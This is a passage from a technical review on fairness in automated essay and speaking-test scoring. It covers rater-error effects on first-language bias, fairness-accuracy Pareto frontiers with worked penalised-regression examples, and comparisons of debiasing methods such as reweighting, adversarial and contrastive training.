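| Native language | Expected from rater error alone | Measured |
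|---|---|---|
| German | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| Chinese | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Korean | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Japanese | −0.20 | −0.33 |

Rater error could therefore explain nearly all of the apparent bias, except about 0.13 points against Japanese speakers, and roughly half of the baseline's CSD. The simulated scorers don't show this effect because they were built from the human scores, including the errors in them.

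The feature screening has the same weakness. By the same calculation, native language would account for about 4% of the variance in a feature that measured the true score exactly, so the 3% rule would have discarded that feature. For the best real feature, which correlated 0.63 with the human scores, the figure would be about 2.4% even without any bias. Some of the 43 discarded features may have failed the screen partly because they were good measures of proficiency, which would also help explain the lost agreement.

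Researchers can avoid this problem by matching people on something other than the score under study. *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) matched 15,000 American school students from ten language backgrounds on listening, reading and writing. In grades 9 to 12, human speaking scores for the other language groups differed from those for matched Spanish speakers by an average of 0.196 standard deviations. The average difference was only 0.025 larger in scores from BERT, a language model fitted to the human ratings. Most of the difference was therefore already in the ratings, though some of it may reflect real differences in speaking ability between matched students.

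### Native language and feature screening in essay scoring

Screening features for group differences at equal scores is called differential feature functioning. Zhang, Dorans and colleagues (2017) had already applied it to e-rater and gender in *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring*. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) lists it among the ways to detect unfairness, but says that testing programs typically perform or report only an SMD. Casabianca and colleagues still recommend it for engines built on generative AI. These sources cover detection, but there is little evidence on how much agreement an essay scorer loses when its developer drops the features that fail, and the developer of a fine-tuned language model has no list of features to drop.

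The three measures themselves have been easier to apply to essays. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) uses all of them, and Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, applied them to eight models on 27,683 essays from a French certification test. They found no bias overall and small biases among essays on which the raters had disagreed. The conditions were favourable, because the sample was balanced across proficiency levels and the languages candidates use in daily life, much like the equalised subset of the speaking test, and the models' rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.90. The reference scores also drew on each candidate's results across three tasks, so they should contain less random error than a single rating. Rater error would be expected to produce biases only where raters disagree, but a real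 bias could also be easier to see in those essays.

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, found a pattern closer to that of the speaking test. Gayed used an open language model fine-tuned on 480 essays to score 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages, with a QWK of 0.702. The public data give human scores only as low, medium or high. Within a band, essays by German speakers scored 0.55 standard deviations above the average, and those by Japanese and Korean speakers scored 0.34 below it. The number of training essays from each group didn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them (56 and 52), but their offsets were −0.34 and +0.11.

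Gayed leaves open whether the model responds to traces of a writer's first language or detects real differences in quality within the wide bands. The data mostly support the second explanation. Raters placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers', so German speakers' essays probably sit nearer the top of whichever band they are in. Ranking the 11 languages by offset gives almost the same order as ranking them by share of essays in the high band, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Hindi speakers, with 58% of essays in the high band, had an offset of +0.29, while Italian speakers, with 28%, had one of −0.01. This difference fits an effect of proficiency better than a preference for European writers. Some bias may remain, but the published bands are too wide to isolate it.

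No essay study here repeats the speaking test's use of a separate model for each language, but *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* tests another way of using group membership. The study added each student's demographic details to the model's input text. On the ASAP 2.0 essays, QWK fell from 0.727 to 0.656, and the number of group comparisons without a significant difference in errors fell from 15 to 12 out of 19. The average score for ELL essays rose from 0.14 to 0.31 points above the raters' average, and for other students' essays from 0.11 to 0.24 points above. Group information need not cause such errors, so the problem is how the model learned to use it. The study also reused training settings that had been tuned on the text-only model. The speaking test's separate regressions avoided such errors because each one set its own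 average to match the raters'.

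## How a frontier between fairness and accuracy is drawn

When Loukina and colleagues dropped 43 features from their speaking-test engine, CSD halved and the correlation with raters fell by 0.04. This single result doesn't show how much the correlation would have fallen with a smaller cut in CSD, or whether another model could have reached the same CSD with better agreement. To find out, a developer has to fit many models that weigh the gap differently and find the Pareto frontier, which is the set of models that no other candidate beats on both fairness and accuracy.

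### The procedure

The developer starts by choosing one measure of accuracy and one measure of the gap. For an essay scorer, these might be the MSE and the machine-human difference in each group's average score. The fitting software then minimises

MSE + λ × (measure of the gap)

instead of the MSE alone. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is a number that the developer sets. At λ = 0 the software returns the ordinary model, and as λ grows it accepts a higher MSE in return for a smaller gap.

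The developer refits the model for perhaps twenty values of λ, usually spaced by a roughly constant ratio (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and so on), because adding a fixed amount to λ changes the model less when λ is already large. Each fitted model scores the same held-out essays, and the developer plots its MSE against its gap. The developer then removes every dominated model. For example, a model with an MSE of 0.33 and a gap of 0.25 dominates one with an MSE of 0.35 and a gap of 0.30, because it is better on both measures. The remaining points form the frontier.

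In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) drew frontiers for four datasets. They varied a limit on unfairness, pooled all the models their algorithm passed through, and discarded the dominated ones. On data about American communities, where the model predicted high violent crime, the frontier was steep at first. For a group making up a tenth of the population, the largest possible difference in false positive rates fell from 26 percentage points to under 5, while overall error rose from 12% to 16%. On data about law students and the bar exam, the frontier was close to a straight line, so each further reduction in unfairness raised error by about the same amount. They treat the choice of a point on the curve as a policy question for experts and stakeholders.

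Setting a maximum score gap between groups and penalising the gap lead to the same models, because every penalised regression has a constrained one with the same solution, as Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*. With a maximum, the developer chooses the largest gap to allow, and with a penalty, how much accuracy to give up for each unit of reduction in the gap.

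### Penalised best linear prediction

A penalty of this kind entered essay scoring through work on true scores at ETS. Best linear prediction estimates an essay's true score from a human rating and a set of essay features. Haberman and Qian (2007) showed in *Linear Prediction of a True Score From a Direct Estimate* that the estimate with the lowest MSE is a weighted average of the rating and the rating that the features predict. Suppose human scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is random rater error, and the features account for 0.5. That leaves 0.3 of true-score variance that only the rating can capture, so the rating gets a weight of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If a rater gives an essay a 4 and the features predict a 3, the estimate is 3.6.

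The features can bring a group difference into a score that would otherwise rest on human judgement. If they predict ratings 0.3 points too low for ELL writers, the combined score will be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 points too low. Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019), in *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, proposed to limit such effects by minimising a weighted combination of the MSE and a quadratic measure of subgroup biases. Writing T for the true score, a simple version is

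E[(S − T)²] + λ × Σ p × (mean of S − T within the group)²

where p is again a group's share of the writers. The squared group means are already one of the two parts of the MSE, so the penalty amounts to counting that part 1 + λ times.

The ETS report *Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays* (Yao, Haberman and Zhang, 2019) addresses a problem that arises when the relation between features and human scores differs between groups, as it may, but a program must normally score everyone by the same rule. The penalised method therefore uses one set of weights for all test-takers and shifts weight away from features that produce group differences.

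Yao and colleagues applied the method to three high-stakes writing tests: the TOEFL, the GRE and Praxis Core, which is for trainee teachers. They aimed to keep much of the accuracy of ordinary best linear prediction. In the ETS report, they conclude that machine features added value in predicting true writing scores and that the penalty effectively suppressed the dependence on group. The abstract gives no figures for the accuracy lost or the bias removed, so it doesn't show how steep the frontier was on any of the three tests. In *Application of Best Linear Prediction and Penalized Best Linear Prediction*, Haberman (2020) examines the practical issues in using the method in ETS's testing programs.

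### A frontier from two features

An invented example shows why reducing a group score gap can lower accuracy. Two groups of equal size have the same distribution of true scores, with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer uses two features. X1 is the true score plus noise of variance 1. X2 is the true score plus noise of variance 0.5, but it is also 0.5 too high for one group and 0.5 too low for the other. The scorer computes a weighted sum of the two features, using the same weights for all writers.

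Any weight on X2 passes the shift into the scores. Since the groups' X2 values are 1 point apart at equal true scores, the gap in machine scores equals the weight on X2. Minimising the penalised objective gives these models:

| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | MSE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.40 |
| 1.67 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.313 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.350 | 0.20 |
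| 15 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.413 | 0.10 |
| Without limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

Closing the first half of the gap adds 0.05 to the MSE, and closing the second half adds 0.15. The frontier follows MSE = 0.30 + 1.25 × (0.40 − gap)², so the added MSE grows with the square of the reduction in the gap. It is close to zero at first because an unpenalised least-squares model is at the minimum of a smooth curve, where a small move in any direction hardly changes the MSE. Real frontiers do not always have this shape, and the one for the bar exam data is a straight line.

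The last row of the table shows the result of deleting X2, as Loukina and colleagues did with features that failed their screen. Keeping X2 at half its original weight removes half the gap, with a quarter of the loss in agreement with human raters. A developer who can accept a gap of 0.20 has no reason to delete the feature.

Both groups lose accuracy, not only the one that X2 had favoured. Because the example is symmetrical, the MSE within each group equals the overall MSE, which has risen from 0.30 to 0.35 at λ = 5. The underscored group's average score moves closer to the correct value, even though its writers' individual scores are less accurate overall.

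Squaring the group errors also matters, because an unsquared penalty can reverse the gap. For continuous scores, Nakamoto and colleagues penalize the signed difference between two groups' mean errors, without squaring it. In the example, a signed penalty closes the gap exactly at λ = 1, but at λ = 2 it produces a gap of 0.40 in the other direction, with an MSE of 1.10. With a squared penalty, the gap approaches zero but never crosses it, so setting λ too high reduces accuracy without reversing the bias.

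All of these models use a faulty feature, X2. It might be an error count from software that mistakes names common in one group's essays for misspellings. If a developer repairs the software so that the shift disappears, the best weights become 0.25 and 0.50, the MSE falls to 0.25 and the gap is zero. The repaired scorer dominates every model in the table. Subtracting each group's shift from X2 would have the same effect, but the scorer would need to know every writer's group. A frontier therefore applies to a particular set of features and a particular rule about what the scorer may use. A steep frontier may be a reason to work on the features before choosing a λ.

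### Chance and selection

The example assumes unlimited data. With a real set of essays, every point on the plot is an estimate, and removing dominated models tends to keep models whose estimates are too favorable by chance.

Some of the luck comes from training, because developers start fine-tuning from partly random weights and show the model the essays in random order. Two runs with the same λ therefore give different models. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, trained each of their models with three seeds. Two settings of their method left gaps of 0.062 and 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.003 and 0.004. Three more seeds could easily reverse that order. Averaging each setting over its seeds before looking for dominated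 models reduces this problem, but separating settings this close takes more than three seeds.

Small groups make the gap axis noisier than the accuracy axis. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of language-model scoring for second-language learners, includes nine studies that compared subgroups, and the median subgroup had 34 participants. If scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, the mean error of 34 writers has a standard error of 0.10, as large as the differences that developers screen for. Casabianca and colleagues point to empirical Bayes methods for estimating SMDs in such groups. These methods pull each group's estimate toward the average of all groups, more strongly when the group is small. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) reports that a test built this way is more robust to small samples than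 traditional tests. However, the estimate of a real gap in a small group also shrinks toward the average.

Choosing λ on the test essays adds a further bias. Suppose twenty models all underscore a group by 0.10, and each is checked on 100 essays from that group, giving the measured error a standard error of 0.06. If the chance errors were independent, the best-looking model would on average appear to have no gap at all. Models tested on the same essays have correlated chance errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The test essays should therefore not be used to choose λ. Kearns and colleagues drew their frontiers on the training data because they were studying how the algorithm behaved, so their curves should not be read as forecasts for new people.

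Even a frontier that avoids all these mistakes falls short of the best one possible. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study linear models that apply one rule to two groups, and define fairness as equal MSE in both. They prove a bound on how far the models a developer fits can lie from the true frontier. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many essays from both groups. They also show that fitting the rule on limited data can raise one group's error and lower the other's, so the model may balance fairness and accuracy differently from the way the developer chose. They cite new statistical tests for whether one model really improves on another in fairness and accuracy, which would be better evidence than its position on a plot.

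### Gaps that the plot leaves out

A model can be on the frontier for one gap measure and dominated for another. Among the three versions of Loukina and colleagues' engine, the one with a separate model for each language dominates the other two when OSD is the gap measure, but all three are on the frontier when CSD is used. A developer should therefore compute the other gap measures for every model on the frontier before choosing a model.

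Averages over broad groups can hide differences within them. A scorer might score ELL boys too low and ELL girls too high by the same amount, and do the reverse for other students, leaving no average difference by gender or ELL status. Kearns and colleagues checked whether this happens when an algorithm equalises error rates on one attribute at a time. On three of their four datasets, the resulting models were much less fair to subgroups defined by combinations of attributes than models trained to be fair to those subgroups. In the smallest dataset, of 396 students and their course results, making the model fairer on single attributes had no consistent effect on fairness to the subgroups.

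With several groups, reporting a single gap also requires a rule for combining the groups' gaps. Weighting by group size, as in the quadratic penalty above, gives small groups as little influence as they have on OSD. Nakamoto and colleagues instead gave each group its own λ and searched for good combinations. Their model predicted which of 67,901 kidney patients would progress to kidney failure, and they measured each group's gap as the difference between that group and white patients in the share of these cases the model identified. One set of weights cut the average gap from 7 percentage points to 1, closed it for Black and Hispanic non-white patients, and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. For Asian patients, who were 2% of the sample, the gap only fell from 15 points to 10. Other weights reduced it to between 2 and 4 points, but the share of all cases identified then fell by 6 to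 11 percentage points. A plot of accuracy against the average gap would show that the first model lost almost no accuracy, but not that a 10-point gap remained for Asian patients.

### Comparing two curves

When two methods' frontiers cross, each method is better over part of the range, so there is no simple answer to which is better overall. Researchers used to compare such methods by picking one model from each. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, showed that the ranking depended on how they picked the model. They tested four methods for removing group information from text classifiers, on a task of predicting people's professions from short biographies, and used seven different rules to pick a model from each method. Every method came first under at least one rule. One method came first when they picked each method's most accurate model, and last when they picked each method's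 fairest.

Han and colleagues proposed comparing the area under the whole curve. The two leading methods scored 44.5 and 44.0 on that measure, which is almost the same. The area also gives weight to models that no testing program would use, and it assumes how much a point of accuracy is worth in points of fairness. To address this, they suggest a partial area, limited to acceptable levels of either accuracy or fairness. For a program that requires a QWK of at least 0.70, it would be simpler to compare the gaps the methods leave at or above that value.

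In a more recent method from Nakamoto and colleagues, the user states how much fairness matters relative to accuracy. The method then chooses the penalty weights by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. In simulations, they repeated the process 1,000 times per setting and plotted every result to show the spread. Their method's results clustered near the frontier when groups were of moderate size, but many fell far from it when all groups were small.

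### Few frontiers for essays

No essay-scoring study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have plotted a full frontier. Gayed audited a single fine-tuned model. Fan and Yun tried only three values of one setting in their contrastive method, which trains a model to represent equally good essays alike, and they write that the value they chose lies on the Pareto frontier. That value had both the highest QWK and the smallest gap, so it is the only point on their frontier, and we can't tell from it how much QWK would fall if the gap were reduced further. They also describe a training set and a test set, but no third set for choosing between the values.

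Part of the reason may be that developers fine-tune language models on small batches of essays. Fan and Yun, for example, used batches of 16. In the ASAP 2.0 essays, where about 13% of the writers are second-language learners, such a batch has about two essays from that group. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, the squared mean error of two essays averages 0.18 even when the model has no bias, so a quadratic penalty computed batch by batch would mostly respond to noise. Larger batches, or a running average of each group's error, would help. The number of runs needed is manageable for models this small, since ten values of λ with five seeds each would take fifty runs. Until someone does them, the evidence on essays consists mainly of comparisons between an ordinary model and one or two corrected versions. These can show how much agreement with human raters a correction lost, but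 not whether another correction could have lost less.

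## Experiments that change how the model is trained

Few studies compare an ordinary essay scorer with a corrected version, because most research only measures unfairness. *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage*, for example, found that three types of scoring model had different biases by gender, race and socioeconomic status, but took only a step towards reducing them. Fan and Yun, however, trained the same language model in four ways on the same essays, and the version with the smallest score gap between groups also agreed best with human raters.

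### Reweighting, adversaries and matched pairs

Training normally minimises the average error over all essays, so a group's influence on the model is proportional to its size. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect for short answers on the California Science Test. ELL students wrote about 14% of the answers, so their errors make up about 14% of the average. High-scoring ELL answers are less than 1% of the data and have almost no influence. Reweighting multiplies the errors on a group's essays by a number above 1 so that they count for more.

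Reweighting can help when the model fits a group badly because the group is small, but it does not correct a feature that mismeasures that group's essays. In the invented two-feature scorer from the discussion of frontiers, X2 was half a point too high for one group and half a point too low for the other. If the developer counts every essay from the underscored group four times, that group's mean error shrinks from −0.20 to −0.09, but the other group's grows from +0.20 to +0.34, because the refitted model mostly adds a constant to everyone's score. The gap between the groups widens from 0.40 to 0.43, and the MSE rises from 0.300 to 0.318. X2 also gains weight, because its shift is constant within each group and most of the weighted data now comes from one group.

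Adversarial training works on the representation, the list of numbers from which the model's final layer computes a score. The developer adds a second small network, the adversary, that predicts the writer's group from the same representation. Training improves the adversary's predictions and, at the same time, adjusts the language model to minimise

scoring error − λ × (adversary's error)

so that the scores stay accurate while the adversary does badly. There is usually plenty of group information to remove. Wang and colleagues found that a linear rule could tell ELL answers from other answers with the same human score, using representations from the language model BERT. Given one answer of each kind, the rule would pick out the ELL answer about 80% of the time.

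If adversarial training succeeds completely, the representation has the same distribution in every group, and so do the scores. This is statistical parity, which most testing researchers reject as a goal for essay scores. In a test sample from ASAP 2.0, raters gave ELL essays an average of 2.51 and other essays 3.03. With 13% of writers in the ELL group, any scorer without a raw gap has an MSE of at least 0.13 × 0.87 × 0.52², or about 0.03 squared score points, however good its features are. This minimum is small for one modest-sized group, but removing group information can also remove information about quality. ESL essays tend to contain more grammatical errors, which raters count, so a representation that can't be used to identify ESL writers must omit some of the evidence for the score.

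Contrastive training changes the distances between representations. A common version uses three essays at a time: an anchor, an essay with the same human score, and an essay with a different one. The penalty is

max(0, distance to same-score essay − distance to different-score essay + m)

where m is a margin that the developer chooses. With distances of 0.5 and 0.6 and a margin of 0.2, the penalty is 0.1, and it reaches zero once the different-score essay is at least 0.2 further away than the same-score one. To reduce a group gap, the developer takes the anchor and the same-score essay from different groups. Fan and Yun align the groups in both directions, so that ESL essays move towards equally good essays by other students and the reverse.

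Matching in this way removes group information only among essays with the same human score, which is what a group-blind scorer requires. A scorer that reproduced the human scores perfectly would meet that condition even if one group wrote better on average, but it would not meet the adversary's condition, which penalises all group information. This difference comes more from the matching than from the type of network, since a developer could also give the adversary the human score and penalise only the group information that the score doesn't account for.

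### Four versions of one model

Fan and Yun combined ASAP 2.0 with ELLIPSE, the collection written entirely by English learners, for a total of 30,778 essays. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a language model of moderate size, with three seeds for each version. Their main fairness measure is how far the machine scores of high-scoring ESL essays fall below those of equally rated essays by other students, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results in the third version of their paper, dated 3 November 2026:

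| Training method | QWK | Gap among high-scoring essays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.728 | 0.103 |
| Reweighting | 0.732 | 0.094 |
| Adversarial | 0.701 | 0.071 |
| Matched contrastive | 0.756 | 0.062 |

The contrastive model dominates the other three on group score gap and agreement with human raters (QWK). Without it, the table would seem to show a trade-off, since going from the reweighted model to the adversarial one cuts the gap by 0.023 but lowers QWK by 0.031. A developer who had only those three models would have good reason to think that reducing the gap lowers agreement.

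Increasing the margin lowered QWK to 0.718, worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and did not narrow the gap further. One likely reason is that essays with adjacent scores are similar, and a large margin keeps pushing them apart after the model can already rank them.

Fan and Yun believe that the contrastive model learned to distinguish valid complex syntax from surface grammatical errors. If so, the ordinary model had been marking essays down for sentence structures that the raters accepted. Removing a false cue like this can raise agreement and narrow the gap, as repairing X2 did. The adversary cannot distinguish a false cue from a real sign of weaker writing that is more common in one group, and its loss of QWK is consistent with this.

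### Is the trade-off avoidable?

Fan and Yun conclude that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is not inherent. Their table supports a narrow version of this claim, since one correction improved on ordinary fine-tuning in both respects. But they measured the gap between groups on essays with equal human scores, whereas the theorems that prove a loss of accuracy is unavoidable concern the raw gap. The experiment also doesn't establish how much agreement would be lost by reducing the gap below 0.062, since the only relevant model lost agreement without becoming fairer.

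A more serious problem is that group is confounded with corpus. About 13% of the writers in ASAP 2.0 are second-language learners, who account for a little over 3,000 essays, while ELLIPSE contributes 6,482. Roughly two thirds of the ESL essays therefore come from a collection with its own prompts, its own rubric and a five-point scale instead of a six-point one. If both scales are converted to run from 0 to 1, a 5 in ELLIPSE becomes 1.0 and a 5 in ASAP 2.0 becomes 0.8. If two essays with those scores are equally good, a scorer that judged quality perfectly would give them the same score, and would appear to score the ESL writer too low by up to 0.2.

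Matched pairs could close that sort of gap by teaching the model how the ELLIPSE raters used their scale. QWK would also rise because the model would predict ELLIPSE scores better, even if no bias against ESL writing had been removed. This is harder to rule out because Fan and Yun calculate QWK separately for each corpus and then average the results, which gives ELLIPSE half the weight with about a fifth of the essays. A gain of 0.056 on ELLIPSE alone would produce the whole improvement of 0.028. A cleaner test would use only ASAP 2.0, where ESL writers and their classmates answered the same prompts under the same rubric.

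That test would have too few strong ESL essays, though. Only 200 essays in ASAP 2.0 have the top score of 6. If ESL writers wrote 13% of those, which is probably an overestimate, a test set of one fifth of the data would include about five top-scoring ESL essays. The gap among high scorers is therefore likely to depend heavily on ELLIPSE. It also doesn't measure scoring errors for weaker ESL writers, whom shrinkage may well overscore.

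Part of the measured gap may come from rater error, as in the speaking test. If a fifth of the score variance is random rater error, then based on the ASAP 2.0 averages, a perfect scorer would still score ELL essays about 0.10 points below other essays with the same human score, or 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale. That is a third of the gap that remained with the contrastive model, so a measured gap of zero is probably the wrong target.

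The contrastive method also lowers scores by about 0.03 overall. Adding a constant would correct this without changing the gap. Without that correction, the gap may have narrowed more because strong essays by other students lost points than because strong ESL essays gained them. This matters if the goal is to give ESL writers the scores they earned.

Three seeds are few, but the contrastive model's gap is 0.009 smaller than the adversarial model's, which is three times its standard deviation across seeds (0.003). The QWK gain of 0.004 from reweighting is too small to take seriously. Variation across seeds also doesn't reflect the effect of which essays ended up in the test set, which is probably the larger source of error for high-scoring ESL writers.

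The evidence that adversarial training lowers agreement with human raters is weaker than Fan and Yun's paper suggests. The paper cites Yang and colleagues' 2024 comparison of finished scoring models, but that study tested no debiasing method. For essays, the evidence therefore comes from one adversarial model in one experiment.

### Reweighting and adversaries outside essay scoring

Repeating a group's answers in the training set has nearly the same effect as giving them a larger weight. Wang and colleagues tried this with five science questions, each scored 0, 1 or 2. To imitate a small testing program, they fine-tuned BERT on only 1% of the available training answers, then added 20 repeated copies of high-scoring ELL answers. They repeated everything with ten seeds. The gap in this table is the machine's raw gap between ELL and other students minus the raters' raw gap, in score points:

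| Question | Gap, ordinary | Gap, oversampled | QWK, ordinary | QWK, oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0279 | 0.0279 | 0.8977 | 0.9005 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0145 | 0.9615 | 0.9626 |
| 3 | 0.0032 | −0.0006 | 0.9343 | 0.9347 |
| 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0172 | 0.9279 | 0.9297 |
| 5 | 0.0134 | 0.0113 | 0.9425 | 0.9432 |

The average gap is 0.014 with or without oversampling. QWK rose very slightly on all five questions, but the copies gave the model no new language to learn from. The gaps were also tiny to begin with, at most 0.03 points on a two-point scale, and varied more from seed to seed than they changed with oversampling.

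*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested reweighting and an adversary on knowledge tracing, which uses a student's previous answers to predict which skills they have mastered. It covers four model designs and two public datasets. Its fairness measure, ABROCA, is the area between two groups' ROC curves, which describe how well a model separates correct from incorrect answers at every cut-off. Neither method noticeably changed ABROCA in any configuration that preserved accuracy. At full strength, the adversary identified students' groups no better than chance, and a check at low strength confirmed that it could detect group information when it was present. The paper found no useful setting between those two strengths.

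An adversary that fails to identify the group does not guarantee a fairer model, because a model can contain no information about group membership and still predict one group less accurately. The result may carry over to essays only in part, because ABROCA compares how accurately a model ranks students within each group, which is closer to OSA than to a difference in average error.

### Giving the model demographic labels

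Ch'ng and Chua's June 2026 study, *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, took the opposite approach and gave the model demographic information about each essay's writer. The 0.07 drop in QWK described earlier is large enough to need an explanation, and several features of the study's design could explain it.

The researchers used about 24,000 ASAP 2.0 essays and held back a fifth for testing. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, can read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so they cut essays into overlapping pieces and averaged the results. Every piece began with the essay prompt and, in the experimental version, the student's economic status, disability status, ELL status, gender and race, written as text, with "Unknown" for missing entries. Economic and disability status were missing for about 16% of students.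 Each version averaged ten models trained on different parts of the data.

| Group | Human average | Text only, machine − human | With labels, machine − human |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a disability | 2.36 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| No disability | 3.03 | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| ELL | 2.51 | +0.14 | +0.31 |
| Not ELL | 3.03 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 2.77 | +0.12 | +0.29 |
| Not disadvantaged | 3.17 | +0.11 | +0.22 |

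Ch'ng and Chua interpret the right-hand column as a systematic bias in favour of marginalised groups, and attribute the loss of agreement to labels that have little to do with essay scores. But the average human scores in their own table differ by as much as two thirds of a point between groups, which suggests that the labels are related to scores. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* even reports that a classifier given only demographic features reached a QWK of 0.81 with the human scores on one prompt. That is surprisingly high, better than DistilBERT's result from the essays, and it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere. Still, labels that carry some information about human scores need not lower agreement if the model learns to use them well.

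The raw gap between ELL and other students narrowed from 0.49 to 0.45, while the raters' gap was 0.52. A model that used the labels well would have moved its group averages closer to the raters', so this looks like a less accurate scorer with more shrinkage. The training method probably explains why scores rose for every group. Only 200 essays had a score of 6 and 9,021 had a 3, so Ch'ng and Chua weighted errors inversely to how common each score was. Giving the six scores equal total weight is like training on essays that average 3.5, when the real average was about 3. Shrinkage towards 3.5 raises the average of every group in the table, and the lowest-scoring groups rise most.

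The increase in significant group differences, from four to seven out of 19 comparisons, is weaker evidence than the fall in QWK. With 19 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance. Dividing the level by 19 to correct for this leaves each model with one significant difference, between students with and without a disability. The study therefore shows that one simple way of adding labels damaged one small model. Ch'ng and Chua express a similar reservation and suggest trying designs that process the labels separately from the text.

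Large language models can respond to demographic labels without being trained on them. In *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, three models scored 652 short texts with and without demographic information about the writer, and including it raised scores for several groups. Some details, such as religion, were assigned at random, so the writing could not explain any effect they had. Leaving out the labels may not prevent bias. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that GPT-4o's scoring bias was larger when it could identify a writer's first language from the essay. Essays that reveal a first language probably also contain more errors, so recognition may not be the cause. A developer who only writes prompts for such a model has no training step in which to add an adversary or matched pairs.

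### Separate cut-off points

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and adjust how they turn its output into decisions. No essay-scoring study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either this approach or a direct penalty on the gap and reported both agreement and the remaining gap. The nearest example in education is *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which is about early-warning systems that predict which students are at risk. It sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the same proportion of each group, such as half, lies above it.

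For essays with a pass mark, equal pass rates would force the program to disagree with the raters if the raters pass the groups at different rates. In the earlier invented example, group B has 20% of the writers and an average human score 0.6 below group A's. If scores are normally distributed and the pass mark is the overall average, the raters pass 55% of A and 31% of B. A program that passes half of each group must then disagree with the raters on at least 5% of A's essays and 19% of B's, or about 8% of all decisions.

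Cut-offs that reproduce the raters' pass rates avoid this, but they can require a higher machine score from the lower-scoring group, which may be unwelcome. In that example, the group-blind scorer with a correlation of 0.8 passes 35% of B at a cut-off of 0, because shrinkage overscores the group. The raters pass 31%, so matching their pass rates means raising B's cut-off to 0.08 and lowering A's to −0.02. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes another common aim, choosing cut-offs that equalise error rates between groups, and methods that change only the decisions for people close to the boundary.

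All of these methods can give two writers with the same machine score different results because of their group, and they need a rule for people who belong to several groups. *Fairness Theatre* adjusted its cut-offs separately for age, gender and residency, so the same student could be above the cut-off for one attribute and below it for another. It also tried xOrder, which reorders the predictions of two groups relative to each other, and found that a group's results depended on which other group it was compared with.

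## Experiments that change the training data

To use separate cut-offs, a testing program must know the group of every writer who takes the test. A developer who changes the training data needs that information only while building the scorer, which then applies one rule to everybody. Changing the training data also addresses a shortage of essays from one group, a cause of score gaps that involves no conflict between fairness and accuracy.

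### How a shortage of examples causes a gap

Suppose ELL students' writing differs so much from other students' writing that a scorer can learn to judge it only from ELL essays. If the scorer is a weighted sum with k weights, and the developer fits it by least squares to n of those essays, its expected MSE on new ones is roughly

MSE = σ² × (1 + k/n)

where σ² is the MSE that would remain with unlimited training essays. With 20 weights and σ² = 0.36, the MSE is about 0.40 for 200 essays, 0.37 for 1,000 and 0.36 for 30,000. The scorer is therefore less accurate for a group with 200 training essays than for one with 30,000, even if both groups are equally easy to score. More essays from the small group would reduce its error, and the overall MSE would fall too. Reweighting can't add information in this way, because it only makes the same essays count for more.

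ELL essays have a lot in common with other essays, so a scorer learns something about one group from the other. How much it learns probably depends on how similarly the model represents the two groups' texts. *Representation Matters* (2021) treated the groups' shares of a training set as a design choice that can improve accuracy. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reported that a group does not always benefit from a larger share, and that the separation between groups in the model's representation predicts when it will. By that standard, the share of ELL essays could well matter, since a simple rule could usually distinguish ELL students' science answers from other students' answers with the same score.

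### Changing the mix of short science answers

The most direct test used short science answers, not essays. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo et al. (2025) fine-tuned BERT separately for each of 21 questions. For each question, they trained one version on answers from English language learners (ELLs) only, one on answers from other students only, one on both groups in their natural proportions, and one on both in equal numbers. The four training sets for a question were the same size, which was set by the number of ELL answers available. According to the methods section, six questions had about 30,000 ELL answers each, five had about 1,000 and ten had about 200 (in the abstract, ten questions had about 30,000 and six had about 200).

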